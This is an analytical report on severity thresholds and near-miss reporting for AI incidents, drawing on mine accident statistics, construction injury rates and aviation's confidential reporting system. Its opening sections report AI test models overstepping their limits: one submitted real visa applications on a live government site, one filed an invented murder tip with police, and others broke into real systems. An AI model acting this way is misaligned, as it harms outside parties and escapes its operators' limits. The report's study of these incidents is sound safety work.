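# Severity thresholds and near misses in AI incident reporting

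## What a severity threshold is and what it leaves out

Incident reporting means recording events in which something went wrong, or nearly did, and sending the record to someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and governments have recently begun to ask the same of companies that develop AI. Laws that require reporting usually do so only above a severity threshold, the level at which a report becomes compulsory. Below it, the organisation decides whether to report. The threshold saves a good deal of work for organisations and those who receive their reports, because minor events far outnumber serious ones. But it may delay action on a dangerous fault, because a fault that eventually kills someone may have occurred dozens of times before without hurting anybody, and the organisation would not have had to report those earlier events.

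An episode from 2026 is typical of the events that fall below the severity threshold. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was testing a model on filling out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model submitted one application in May and 19 more in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic discovered the submissions in late September and told the department on 8 October.

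Anthropic's engineers clearly should have heard about this incident, and so should the State Department, which had twenty bogus applications to deal with. The case for telling other developers is nearly as strong, since they run similar tests. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that when a more serious breach by OpenAI's models became public in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

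Whether a government should be told about an incident is less settled. The White House declared on 9 October that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", but the statement did not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues point out that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. A legal threshold does not necessarily change that. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites California officials who said that the OpenAI breach of the AI company Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

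### Hazards, near misses and harm

Safety researchers classify problems by how far they have progressed toward harm, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, before any event has occurred. In the visa case, the hazard was an agent with forms to fill in and access to live websites, and it existed before any practice copy failed to load. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. A harm event is an event that caused harm.

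A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a serious accident, so both hazards and near misses can be precursors. A cracked pipe is a precursor because engineers can trace the steps from the crack to an accident. Whether a model submitting the wrong web form is also a precursor depends on how AI accidents happen, and people disagree about that.

Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on which outcome is used to define an incident. If that outcome is harm, the visa applications were a near miss. The US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA use loss of control instead in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They call it a "control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks its operator's limits in the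 process, even if this affects nobody outside. By that definition, the visa applications look like a full incident. It would be a near miss if, for example, the model had tried to reach the live site and a network filter had stopped it. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that most policy definitions, including the EU's, rely on realised harm, and they list the border between a near miss and a realised incident among the unsolved problems.

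Severity needs a similar distinction between actual severity, which is how much harm an event did, and potential severity, which is how much it could plausibly have done had one or two circumstances differed. The two can differ widely, as another Anthropic test shows. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one of them, the Philadelphia police department's site for tips on unsolved murders, the model submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real killing. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September.

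The actual severity was low. The event left a false entry in police records and caused some justified anger when the department found out. If the email had reached a detective's inbox, the detective might have spent weeks looking for a witness who does not exist, and perhaps questioned people who had nothing to do with the killing. A spam filter prevented this, though nobody had installed it for that purpose. A threshold set on actual severity would exclude the tip, while one set on potential severity might well include it.

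The obvious weakness of potential severity is that it is a judgement. Any event becomes a catastrophe if enough circumstances are changed, which is why the limit is one or two. The judge is also usually the organisation with the most to lose from a high grade. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a group of such cases, describes their real-world impact as minimal and rates them as significantly less severe than the break-ins the company had disclosed over the summer. That ranking may be fair, but the Philadelphia police, who spoke of real victims and grieving families, were clearly using a different standard.

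### What else a reporting rule has to settle

The threshold is only one of the choices in a reporting rule, and it makes little sense apart from the others. Another is whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary. Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries and found that compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm events such as deaths, serious injuries and aircraft collisions, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. Compulsory reporting can work. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The study also found that the wording of these laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell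 by 13%.

A reporting rule also determines who learns the reporter's name. In an open system, the report includes the name. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the name but doesn't disclose it, and in an anonymous system, only the reporter knows it. Fear of reprisal is a main reason people give for not reporting, so confidential and anonymous systems receive more reports. But nobody can contact an anonymous reporter to ask what happened next.

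Both choices depend on what the reports are for. Reports can serve learning, so that the same thing does not happen elsewhere, or accountability, so that whoever caused harm answers for it. Wei and Heim observe that systems aiming at both are rare because the two goals require conflicting designs. Hoefer explains that a candid report on an AI incident may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Another developer needs these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor needs them too, so a company that expects its report to be used in court will write a less candid one.

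The severity threshold often separates the two purposes. Reporting is compulsory above it and a regulator may punish, while below it there is at most a voluntary channel that promises not to. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be penalized for it, since nobody was harmed. Lowering the threshold therefore collects more reports, but it can also move events that people used to discuss freely into the compulsory system, where they have reason to be careful.

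### The arithmetic of early warning

A reporting threshold set at serious harm leaves out near misses that could have served as warnings. Suppose a failure mode occurs 100 times a year across the industry, causing serious harm once and a near miss the other 99 times. The threshold would leave out those 99. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI, but the proportion is plausible. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harm event, which matches the old and much-contested ratio of the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich.

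Suppose also that reports arrive randomly and independently, at an average rate of *r* a year. The mean wait for the first report is then 1/*r* years, and the chance of receiving none in *t* years is exp(−*rt*).

With the threshold at serious harm, *r* is 1 report a year, so the mean wait for the first report is a year. The chance of no report in six months is exp(−0.5), or 61%. Even after a full year, in which the failure has occurred about 100 times, the chance is 37%. If people can also report near misses, and one in five reaches the receiver (a capture rate of 20%), *r* rises to about 20. The mean wait then falls to 18 days, about a twentieth as long, and the chance of six months without a report falls to exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

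The larger number of near-miss reports also makes it easier to tell whether things are getting worse. Suppose the underlying rate doubles, because a new model is more prone to the failure or because more people use it. On average, serious harms go from 1 a year to 2, and near-miss reports from 20 to 40. A year with two serious harms is weak evidence of an increase, since it has an 18% chance of happening at the old rate and a 27% chance at the new one. A rise from 20 near-miss reports to 40 would very rarely happen by chance.

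These figures hold only if every near miss has the same cause as the serious harm. If only a quarter of them do, 5 of the 20 reports a year are relevant, and the mean wait for one rises to about 73 days, which is still a fifth of the wait for a serious harm. The ability to detect a doubling falls further, by an amount that depends on whether anyone sorts the reports. In the table, the receiver raises an alarm when a year's count reaches a set number, chosen in each case so that the chance of a false alarm is about 7 or 8% in a year when nothing has changed.

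| What the receiver counts | Reports a year, before and after the doubling | Alarm at | Chance that the alarm goes off after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 1 → 2 | 3 | 32% |
| Near misses, all relevant | 20 → 40 | 27 | 99% |
| Near misses, a quarter relevant, sorted | 5 → 10 | 9 | 67% |
| Near misses, a quarter relevant, unsorted | 20 → 25 | 27 | 37% |

In the last row, a receiver who counts a noisy stream of reports without sorting them is hardly better at spotting the change than one who waits for disasters, and has twenty times as many reports to handle. Most of the benefit comes from sorting, which is also the most laborious part of the reporting burden (the work of noticing, writing, sorting and investigating reports). Wei and Heim warn that if a threshold is too low, reports of doubtful use can overwhelm the system.

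Real reports depart from the model in other ways, mostly unhelpful. One is that they come in bunches. The visa model filed 19 of its 20 applications in a single month, and Sidhu and colleagues treat whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open question. If the 20 near-miss reports really come as five bursts of four, the mean wait for the first returns to 73 days. The capture rate also changes. After a well-publicised breach, more people check their logs, and if capture rises from 20% to 40%, the count doubles even though the world is no more dangerous than before. Failures also take time to notice. The false murder tip went undiscovered for 72 days. That time is part of the detection delay, which runs from a failure mode's first occurrence to the first report that reaches someone who can act for the whole industry. A reporting rule can shorten the time it takes to notice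 a failure only if it also gets people to look.

Whether a lower threshold is worth having therefore depends on what fraction of near misses share causes with disasters, and the arithmetic rests on an assumption about that fraction. The gain shrinks as the fraction does, and if it is close to zero, near-miss reports mostly record problems with different causes from those of disasters.

The 20% capture rate was a guess at how many near misses people report, and even an organisation that is searching hard can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The scan had skipped a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. The company then widened the search to 481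 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no further case as severe. A near miss that nobody is looking for is less likely to be found than serious incidents that had the company's full attention.

The calculation treats a report as a warning once it arrives, whether or not anyone acts on it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incident information does not by itself enable learning or reduce risk. Somebody has to find the cause, tell the other organisations that share it, and check that they have changed something.

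## Mines: does a count of small accidents predict deaths?

How well a count of near misses warns of disasters depends on the share of near misses that have the same causes as disasters. Workplace safety specialists have argued about that share since 1931, when the insurance engineer Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich studied an American insurer's accident records and concluded that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety manuals usually draw this 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

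Nobody can check the figures, because the insurance files no longer exist. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) adds that Heinrich's definitions of major and minor injuries are unclear. Manuele, the triangle's best-known critic, treats it in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) as a myth that safety professionals accept without adequate evidence. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also noticed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

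In the 1960s Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a new triangle. For every major injury, it had 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that only damaged property and 600 that caused neither injury nor damage. Bird's triangle added the layer for property damage. Bird and Germain also promised companies that if they reported, investigated and prevented the small events at the bottom, the serious injuries at the top would fall in proportion. Rebbitt finds that this promise is still part of safety training.

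### Three claims in one triangle

Someone who cites the triangle may mean that the ratio of small accidents to deaths is roughly constant, so a company can estimate its risk of a death by counting its small accidents. They may also mean that small and large accidents have the same causes, or that a company that reduces its small accidents will reduce its deaths too. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A big factory has more cuts and more deaths than a small one even if knives cause the cuts and forklifts cause the deaths, so the two counts can rise together without a common cause. The factory can also reduce its cuts by handing out gloves without making the forklifts any safer.

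The claim of a constant ratio has held up worst. In figures from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that Rebbitt reproduces, there were 48 no-injury accidents for each reportable injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Researchers who tested the ratio on medication errors didn't find a fixed one either. Paul Difford, who wrote a reply to Manuele, argued that no evidence shows Heinrich was wrong. That is true, in large part because Heinrich's files are lost. Even Difford doubts that a universal ratio would apply to any particular industry or company.

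The evidence is mixed on whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. Manuele argues that fatal accidents often happen without warning from smaller ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, cite one study that found different causes for accidents of different severity and another, on British railways, that found the same causes.

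Contrary to Bird's promise, Manuele thinks that managing small accidents reduces small accidents but not major ones. National figures seem consistent with his view. Rebbitt points out that injury rates have fallen much faster than death rates since the 1990s, and Mendeloff and Burns found that US states with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. But companies can hide minor injuries much more easily than deaths. If they report fewer of their injuries, the official injury rate falls while the death rate stays the same, and poor reporting is the usual explanation for the gap between the two rates.

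### Thirteen years of mine records

Most of this evidence combines data from many workplaces, but a manager or inspector wants to know whether small accidents at one site this year make a death there more likely next year. Yorio and Moore tested this on US mines, which must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Each mine has a permanent identification number, so researchers can follow it from year to year.

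Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), which presented the results to the mining industry, gives the number as 27,466, but the breakdown by type of mine adds up to 27,446. The mines had 772 deaths. Multiple deaths at one mine in the same year count as one fatal event, so that the 29 deaths at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010 would not dominate the results. That leaves 668 fatal events at 574 mines. About 98% of the mines had no deaths.

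Yorio and Moore used logistic regression, which models the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If *p* is the chance of a death next year and *n* is this year's count of one kind of less serious event, the model is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bn*. Each extra event adds *b* to the logarithm, so it multiplies the odds by exp(*b*). A multiplier of 1 means the event has no predictive value. They first fitted a separate model for each kind of event, then a single model with all four kinds and the hours worked at the mine.

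| Kind of event | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds multiplier per extra event | Multiplier adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Lost-time injury | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable injury, no lost time | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of event predicts deaths if the model doesn't adjust for hours worked. But a large mine has more accidents of every kind because more people work there, and after the adjustment, ordinary injuries have almost no predictive value. The adjustment may go too far, since long hours also cause some of the small accidents, so Moore and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as lower and upper bounds. By the model's estimate, doubling the hours worked at a mine raises the odds of a death by about 70%,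 as much as 27 extra near misses would.

Deaths are also so rare that a multiplier of 1.02 changes the risk very little. Based on the paper's figures on how long the mines operated, the chance of a fatal event is roughly 1 in 300 per mine per year. One extra near miss would raise that to about 1 in 294 on the adjusted estimate, or 1 in 278 on the unadjusted one. That difference is too small to justify an inspection by itself, though across thousands of mines it might help inspectors decide which to visit first.

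Both papers say that about 83 near misses would have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. The figure appears to come from dividing 663% by 8%, as though the effects added up. In a logistic model, effects on the odds multiply, so 83 near misses at 1.08 each would multiply the odds by nearly 600. About 25 near misses would match the injury's multiplier of 6.63, and the adjusted estimates give about 16. Both numbers are extrapolations, because few mines had close to 25 near misses in a year. Mines averaged 1.76 in the year before a fatal one.

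The counts don't form a triangle, either. For each death the mines recorded about 2 permanent disabilities, 129 lost-time injuries, 62 lesser reportable injuries and only 29 near misses. Yorio and Moore did find a rough triangle when they grouped mines by the total days of work lost to injuries. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds of a death the following year compared with mines that lost none, and mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds. Losing 1 to 16 days made no difference. However, they chose these bands after trying various others, so the steady increase partly reflects that choice.

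### What a mine reports as a near miss

Oddly, near misses, the mildest events in the table, kept their predictive value when ordinary injuries lost theirs. Mine size partly explains this. Counts of ordinary injuries correlate more strongly with hours worked than counts of near misses do (about 0.35 versus 0.17), so adjusting for hours reduces the predictive value of injury counts more. Yorio and Moore also speculate that the causes of near misses may be closer to the causes of deaths.

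This is easier to believe given what these near misses were. The law lists events that a mine must report even if they hurt nobody, including an unplanned roof fall, an ignition or explosion of gas or dust, a flood, a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes after discovery and a failure of the hoist. About three quarters of the near misses in the study were falls of the roof or of the face, the exposed wall where miners dig. Yorio and Moore remark that these 16,445 events could easily have killed someone. The list in effect excluded trivial near misses, such as a miner tripping and regaining his balance, so mines never had to report them.

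Raw accident rates fit this explanation. Mines about to have a fatal year had 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked, nearly seven times the rate of 0.18 at other mines. Their rate of lost-time injuries was only about twice as high, at 3.62 against 1.70.

Another possible explanation is that near misses indicate the type of mine. Nearly half the mines in the sample dug sand and gravel, mostly in the open, where there is no roof to fall. The models adjust for hours worked but not for the type of mine. A count of roof falls may therefore partly just distinguish underground mines, which are dangerous for many other reasons, from gravel pits. An inspector who already knows which mines are underground would then learn less from the count than the multiplier suggests.

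Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines and data from 2006 to 2017. Near misses again predicted deaths, with a multiplier of 1.03 after adjustment for hours. Permanently disabling injuries no longer did, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the 95% confidence interval for the earlier adjusted estimate ran from 1.05 to 1.82. Lost-time and reportable injuries, which had not been significant after adjustment in the first study, now were, with multipliers of 1.02 and 1.04. The second study is hardly an independent check, because it shares seven years of data with the first, and it used a separate adjusted model for each kind of event. But near misses are the only kind that predicted deaths after adjustment in both studies.

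Yorio and colleagues also tested whether deaths predict later near misses and injuries. In the year after a death, a mine was likely to report 67% more near misses, while its injuries did not change significantly. They take this to mean that miners report more after a colleague dies. If so, a death raises the capture rate, as a well-publicised breach can for AI incidents. But the same pattern would appear if deaths and near misses were both more common at underground mines, since each would then predict the other.

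### Causes missing from the list

Moore and colleagues also list the ten most common causes of each kind of event. The table below shows the causes that matter most for comparing the kinds of event. If a cause is outside the top ten, the table gives an upper limit.

| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of lost-time injuries | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof fall | 73.2% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
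| Powered haulage | 0.4% | 10.0% | 28.9% |
| Machinery | under 0.3% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Slip or fall | under 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.8% |
| Handling material | under 0.3% | 33.7% | under 1.4% |

Roof falls dominate the reported near misses but account for only 9% of the deaths. Powered haulage, which covers trucks, conveyors and other equipment for moving material, accounts for 29% of the deaths but only 0.4% of the near misses. Over 13 years, the mines reported roughly 95 near misses from powered haulage, while about 220 people died from it. The true number of near misses must be higher, because the law doesn't list events such as a truck stopping a foot short of a miner. Haulage, machinery and slips together caused 57% of the deaths but account for less than 1% of the near-miss reports.

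Injury reports cover haulage better, but most of them are about other kinds of accidents. A third of lost-time injuries came from handling material, which is not among the ten leading causes of death. A mine that bought better lifting equipment could cut its lost-time injuries substantially without much changing its chance of a death. Handling material also caused 46% of the permanent disabilities, which may be one reason disabling injuries did not predict deaths in the second study.

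Moore and colleagues nonetheless conclude that efforts to reduce lesser events should reduce deaths "regardless of whether a common cause is shared". They reason that a mine whose managers take small accidents seriously will develop a better attitude to safety in general. They may be right, but the two studies only compare mines with high and low counts. Neither examines what happens when a mine tries to lower its count, which it can do most easily by no longer reporting accidents.

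### Construction and airlines

Outside mining, simple counts have mostly been worse at predicting deaths. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. Companies use this rate to choose contractors and judge managers. In 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, 96 to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and the rate had no association with deaths. The paper gives the total time worked as 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right because it would require over 100 million full-time workers, but 3.26 billion would be plausible.

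The same paper illustrates this randomness with a company that has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours. Its rate is 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1 reliably to one decimal place.

The lack of association between the recordable rate and deaths deserves less weight than Hallowell and colleagues give it. A measure that is almost entirely noise won't correlate with anything, even if small and large accidents have common causes. The study is stronger evidence against using the rate as an early warning, because a company that does so will be reacting mostly to chance. The rate also gives a cut finger that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it omits near misses that could have killed someone.

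Among airlines, the relationship may even be negative. Slides from 1997 by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, posted by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019), compare the major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996. The correlation with passengers' risk of death was −0.10 for incidents alone, −0.21 for accidents and incidents together, −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents alone. Barnett argued that dropping the minor events should have improved the measure but made it worse. With only about ten major airlines, though, a correlation of −0.34 could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that airlines with more minor events showed no sign of being more deadly. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell to a third of its earlier level.

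*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) measures the risk of death directly instead. It estimates that a passenger who took one random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years, or some 7 million flights, before dying in a crash. This measure is clearly relevant, but an airline has to fly millions of flights before its record means much.

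Yorio and colleagues, who cite similar findings from construction and commercial aviation, mention a theory for why a worse record of minor events might go with fewer deaths. According to this theory, pressure to show low numbers teaches people to keep risks secret, so danger builds up while the record looks good. Any count of small events depends on both how dangerous a workplace is and how willing its people are to report, so a dangerous workplace can have a low count if people report little. Ranking companies by their near-miss reports may therefore make the most candid company look like the worst.

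### Sorting accidents by hazard

The Dutch labour inspectorate's records may help explain these conflicting results. A manual from the Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2018), describes a database of about 23,000 accidents that the inspectorate investigated, grouped into 36 occupational hazards, with a diagram for each hazard showing the paths that led to the accidents. The safety researcher Linda Bellamy analysed 23,000 such accidents in 2015 and concluded, as Yorio and colleagues report, that frequent, less severe accidents provide information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same hazard category. For example, an investigator can learn about fatal falls from a fall that broke an ankle, but not from a cut finger.

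The Dutch data cover only accidents serious enough to report and investigate, so the finding applies most directly to injuries of differing severity, and extending it to near misses requires a further inference. But it fits the rest of the evidence well. The construction companies' recordable rate, which combines all hazards, has no predictive value, while the mines' near-miss list, which covers a handful of deadly hazards, has a little. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board likewise advised regulators not to use ordinary injury data to decide which plants to inspect.

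The obvious next test would be whether near misses from roof falls predict deaths from roof falls, and whether near misses from hoists predict deaths from hoists. Moore and colleagues did not run their models by cause because each cause had too few deaths for a meaningful analysis, even with 13 years of data from an entire national industry. This problem affects the whole subject, because sorting events by hazard makes them more relevant but leaves fewer disasters in each category to check them against.

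Some construction researchers now count hazards instead of accidents. For *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues sent trained assessors to watch crews in 31 utility and construction companies. The assessors noted every high-energy hazard, such as a suspended load or a vehicle moving near people on foot, and whether it had a safeguard that would still work if somebody made a mistake. Each additional percentage point in the share of hazards with such a safeguard was associated with about 3% fewer serious and fatal injuries over the following four months.

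That is promising, particularly because the mine list misses hazards like vehicles near people on foot. But the evidence is thin. The companies had only 106 serious or fatal injuries in 22 months of records, four of them deaths, and the study is purely correlational. It also found that companies with better safety briefings had more serious injuries afterwards. Bayona and colleagues suggest that these companies may simply report more completely, but chance could produce the same result in a sample this small.

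The surviving part of Heinrich's idea is that small events can warn of large ones of the same kind. The kind of event matters more than the count. A reporting rule can therefore gather useful warnings from events well short of actual harm, provided it names events that can lead to disaster, as the mine rule does with roof falls. Where the list has a gap, as it does for trucks, people can go on dying without a single report of a near miss. Regulators wrote the mine list knowing that roofs, gas and hoists had killed many miners. AI has no comparable record of disasters, so anyone drafting such a list for AI must reason about which events are precursors, and will probably omit some, as the mine list omits those involving trucks.

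## Airlines: confidential near-miss reports and the 2025 collision over Washington

Aviation's scheme for collecting near-miss reports, which several other industries have copied, began with a warning that stayed inside one company. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles, west of the city, because high crosswinds had stopped landings at National. The aircraft was still 44 miles out when the controller told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although that altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. His chart also showed a minimum of 3,400 feet, but he decided it didn't apply to his course. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

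Six weeks earlier another crew, from United Airlines according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, had made the same mistake on the same approach. They landed normally and realised how low they had been only when they went over the chart afterwards. Their airline had recently started a programme that let pilots report mistakes anonymously and without risking punishment, and the crew used it. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the US, describes how the airline responded. It contacted the Dulles tower and asked several of its other pilots to interpret the chart. All of them read it correctly, so the airline made no recommendation to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sent a notice only to its own crews, which TWA's pilots did not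 see.

Asking several pilots was a weak test because, if one pilot in ten misreads a chart, five chosen at random will all read it correctly 59% of the time.

Pilots and controllers also had no formal way to report such unsafe procedures to the FAA, and witnesses told the investigators that people kept quiet for fear of punishment. But the Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion, which it had known about for several years, as a contributing cause of the crash. The reporting system that grew out of the accident made it much easier to report hazards, but did less to ensure that anyone acted on the reports.

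### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975 but soon handed the job to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

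Anyone involved in aviation can send a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Two analysts, both experienced aviation staff, read each report within five working days. They decide whether it describes a danger that requires an immediate warning, and they group reports of the same event. They then choose some reports for detailed analysis and may telephone the reporter to clarify details, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous. Finally, NASA removes all identifying details, destroys the original and puts the edited version in a public database. The reporter gets back the strip of the form with the name and date as proof of filing.

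The proof matters because the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for a violation if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, though it will still record the violation. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It is also unavailable to anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement.

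A report therefore works as insurance. A pilot who has drifted off an assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed, and spending half an hour on a form removes most of the risk of a penalty. The waiver protects individuals, since companies do not file, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers would mainly have to protect companies. The waiver also affects which events people report, because those who may have broken a rule have a stronger reason to file than those who saw a dangerous but legal manoeuvre and have only a sense of duty to prompt them.

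The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their internal schemes. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. NASA doesn't say what share analysts examine in full, but it can't be very large. If an analyst costs $75 an hour, the labour budget pays for about 18 minutes per report, including the time of the two people who screen it.

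When analysts spot a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that could fix it. They use an Alert Bulletin for urgent problems and a "For Your Information" notice for others, and NASA discusses some of these problems with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026). NASA does not verify the reports and has no authority to correct the problems they describe.

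Some alerts clearly lead to corrections. One in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while waiting, near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for it. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. As in the TWA case, though on a smaller scale, pilots and controllers had different ideas of where an aircraft would go. Another alert that year led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger, better-placed painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway.

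NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The reports' influence is harder to establish for this rule than for a chart, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What was on record before the collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, the airport TWA 514 had been trying to reach. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

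The hazard had existed for decades. Helicopter Route 4 followed the river's east bank and crossed beneath the path of airliners landing on runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet there. The NTSB's full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed over the water.

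Controllers relied on "visual separation" to keep the helicopter and the airliner apart. Under this procedure, the controller points out the airliner, and the helicopter pilot confirms seeing it and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night the Army instructor pilot twice confirmed seeing the airliner, but was probably looking at the lights of a different aircraft. The helicopter was also flying at about 278 feet, while its altimeter probably read about 100 feet lower.

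After the crash, investigators gathered records from various organisations about airliners and helicopters near the airport. One major source was ASIAS, a programme in which the FAA and airlines pool safety data.

| Record | What it counted | Number | Who had it before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, October 2021 to December 2024 | Passes under 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and under 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
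| The same radar data | Passes under 1,500 feet apart horizontally and under 200 feet vertically | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |
| A second radar system, January 2018 to February 2025 | Passes within 500 feet, for helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | 348 | FAA |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls, out of 16,116 reports about the airport | 85 | Airlines (their own reports), ASIAS |
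| Controllers' compulsory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | Close calls, out of 172,518 reports | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS public database, 1988 to 2024 | Close calls | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | Near misses near the airport | 0 | Army |

(The two counts of 85 are a coincidence.) The 15,214 passes average 390 a month. Most were probably not near misses, because the helicopter pilot saw the airliner and passed it as planned. But when controllers are not using visual separation, the rules at this airport require aircraft to be at least a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, and all 15,214 passes were closer than both limits. This means that thousands of times a year, an airliner's safety depended on a helicopter pilot having identified the right aircraft.

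Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year on close calls with helicopters, while radar recorded about 4,700 passes a year. A pass that went as planned broke no rule and often alarmed nobody, so there was nothing to report and no penalty to avoid by reporting. The reports that did come in were also hard to find, because close calls with helicopters made up about 1 in 190 of the pilots' reports about the airport and 1 in 1,900 of the controllers'.

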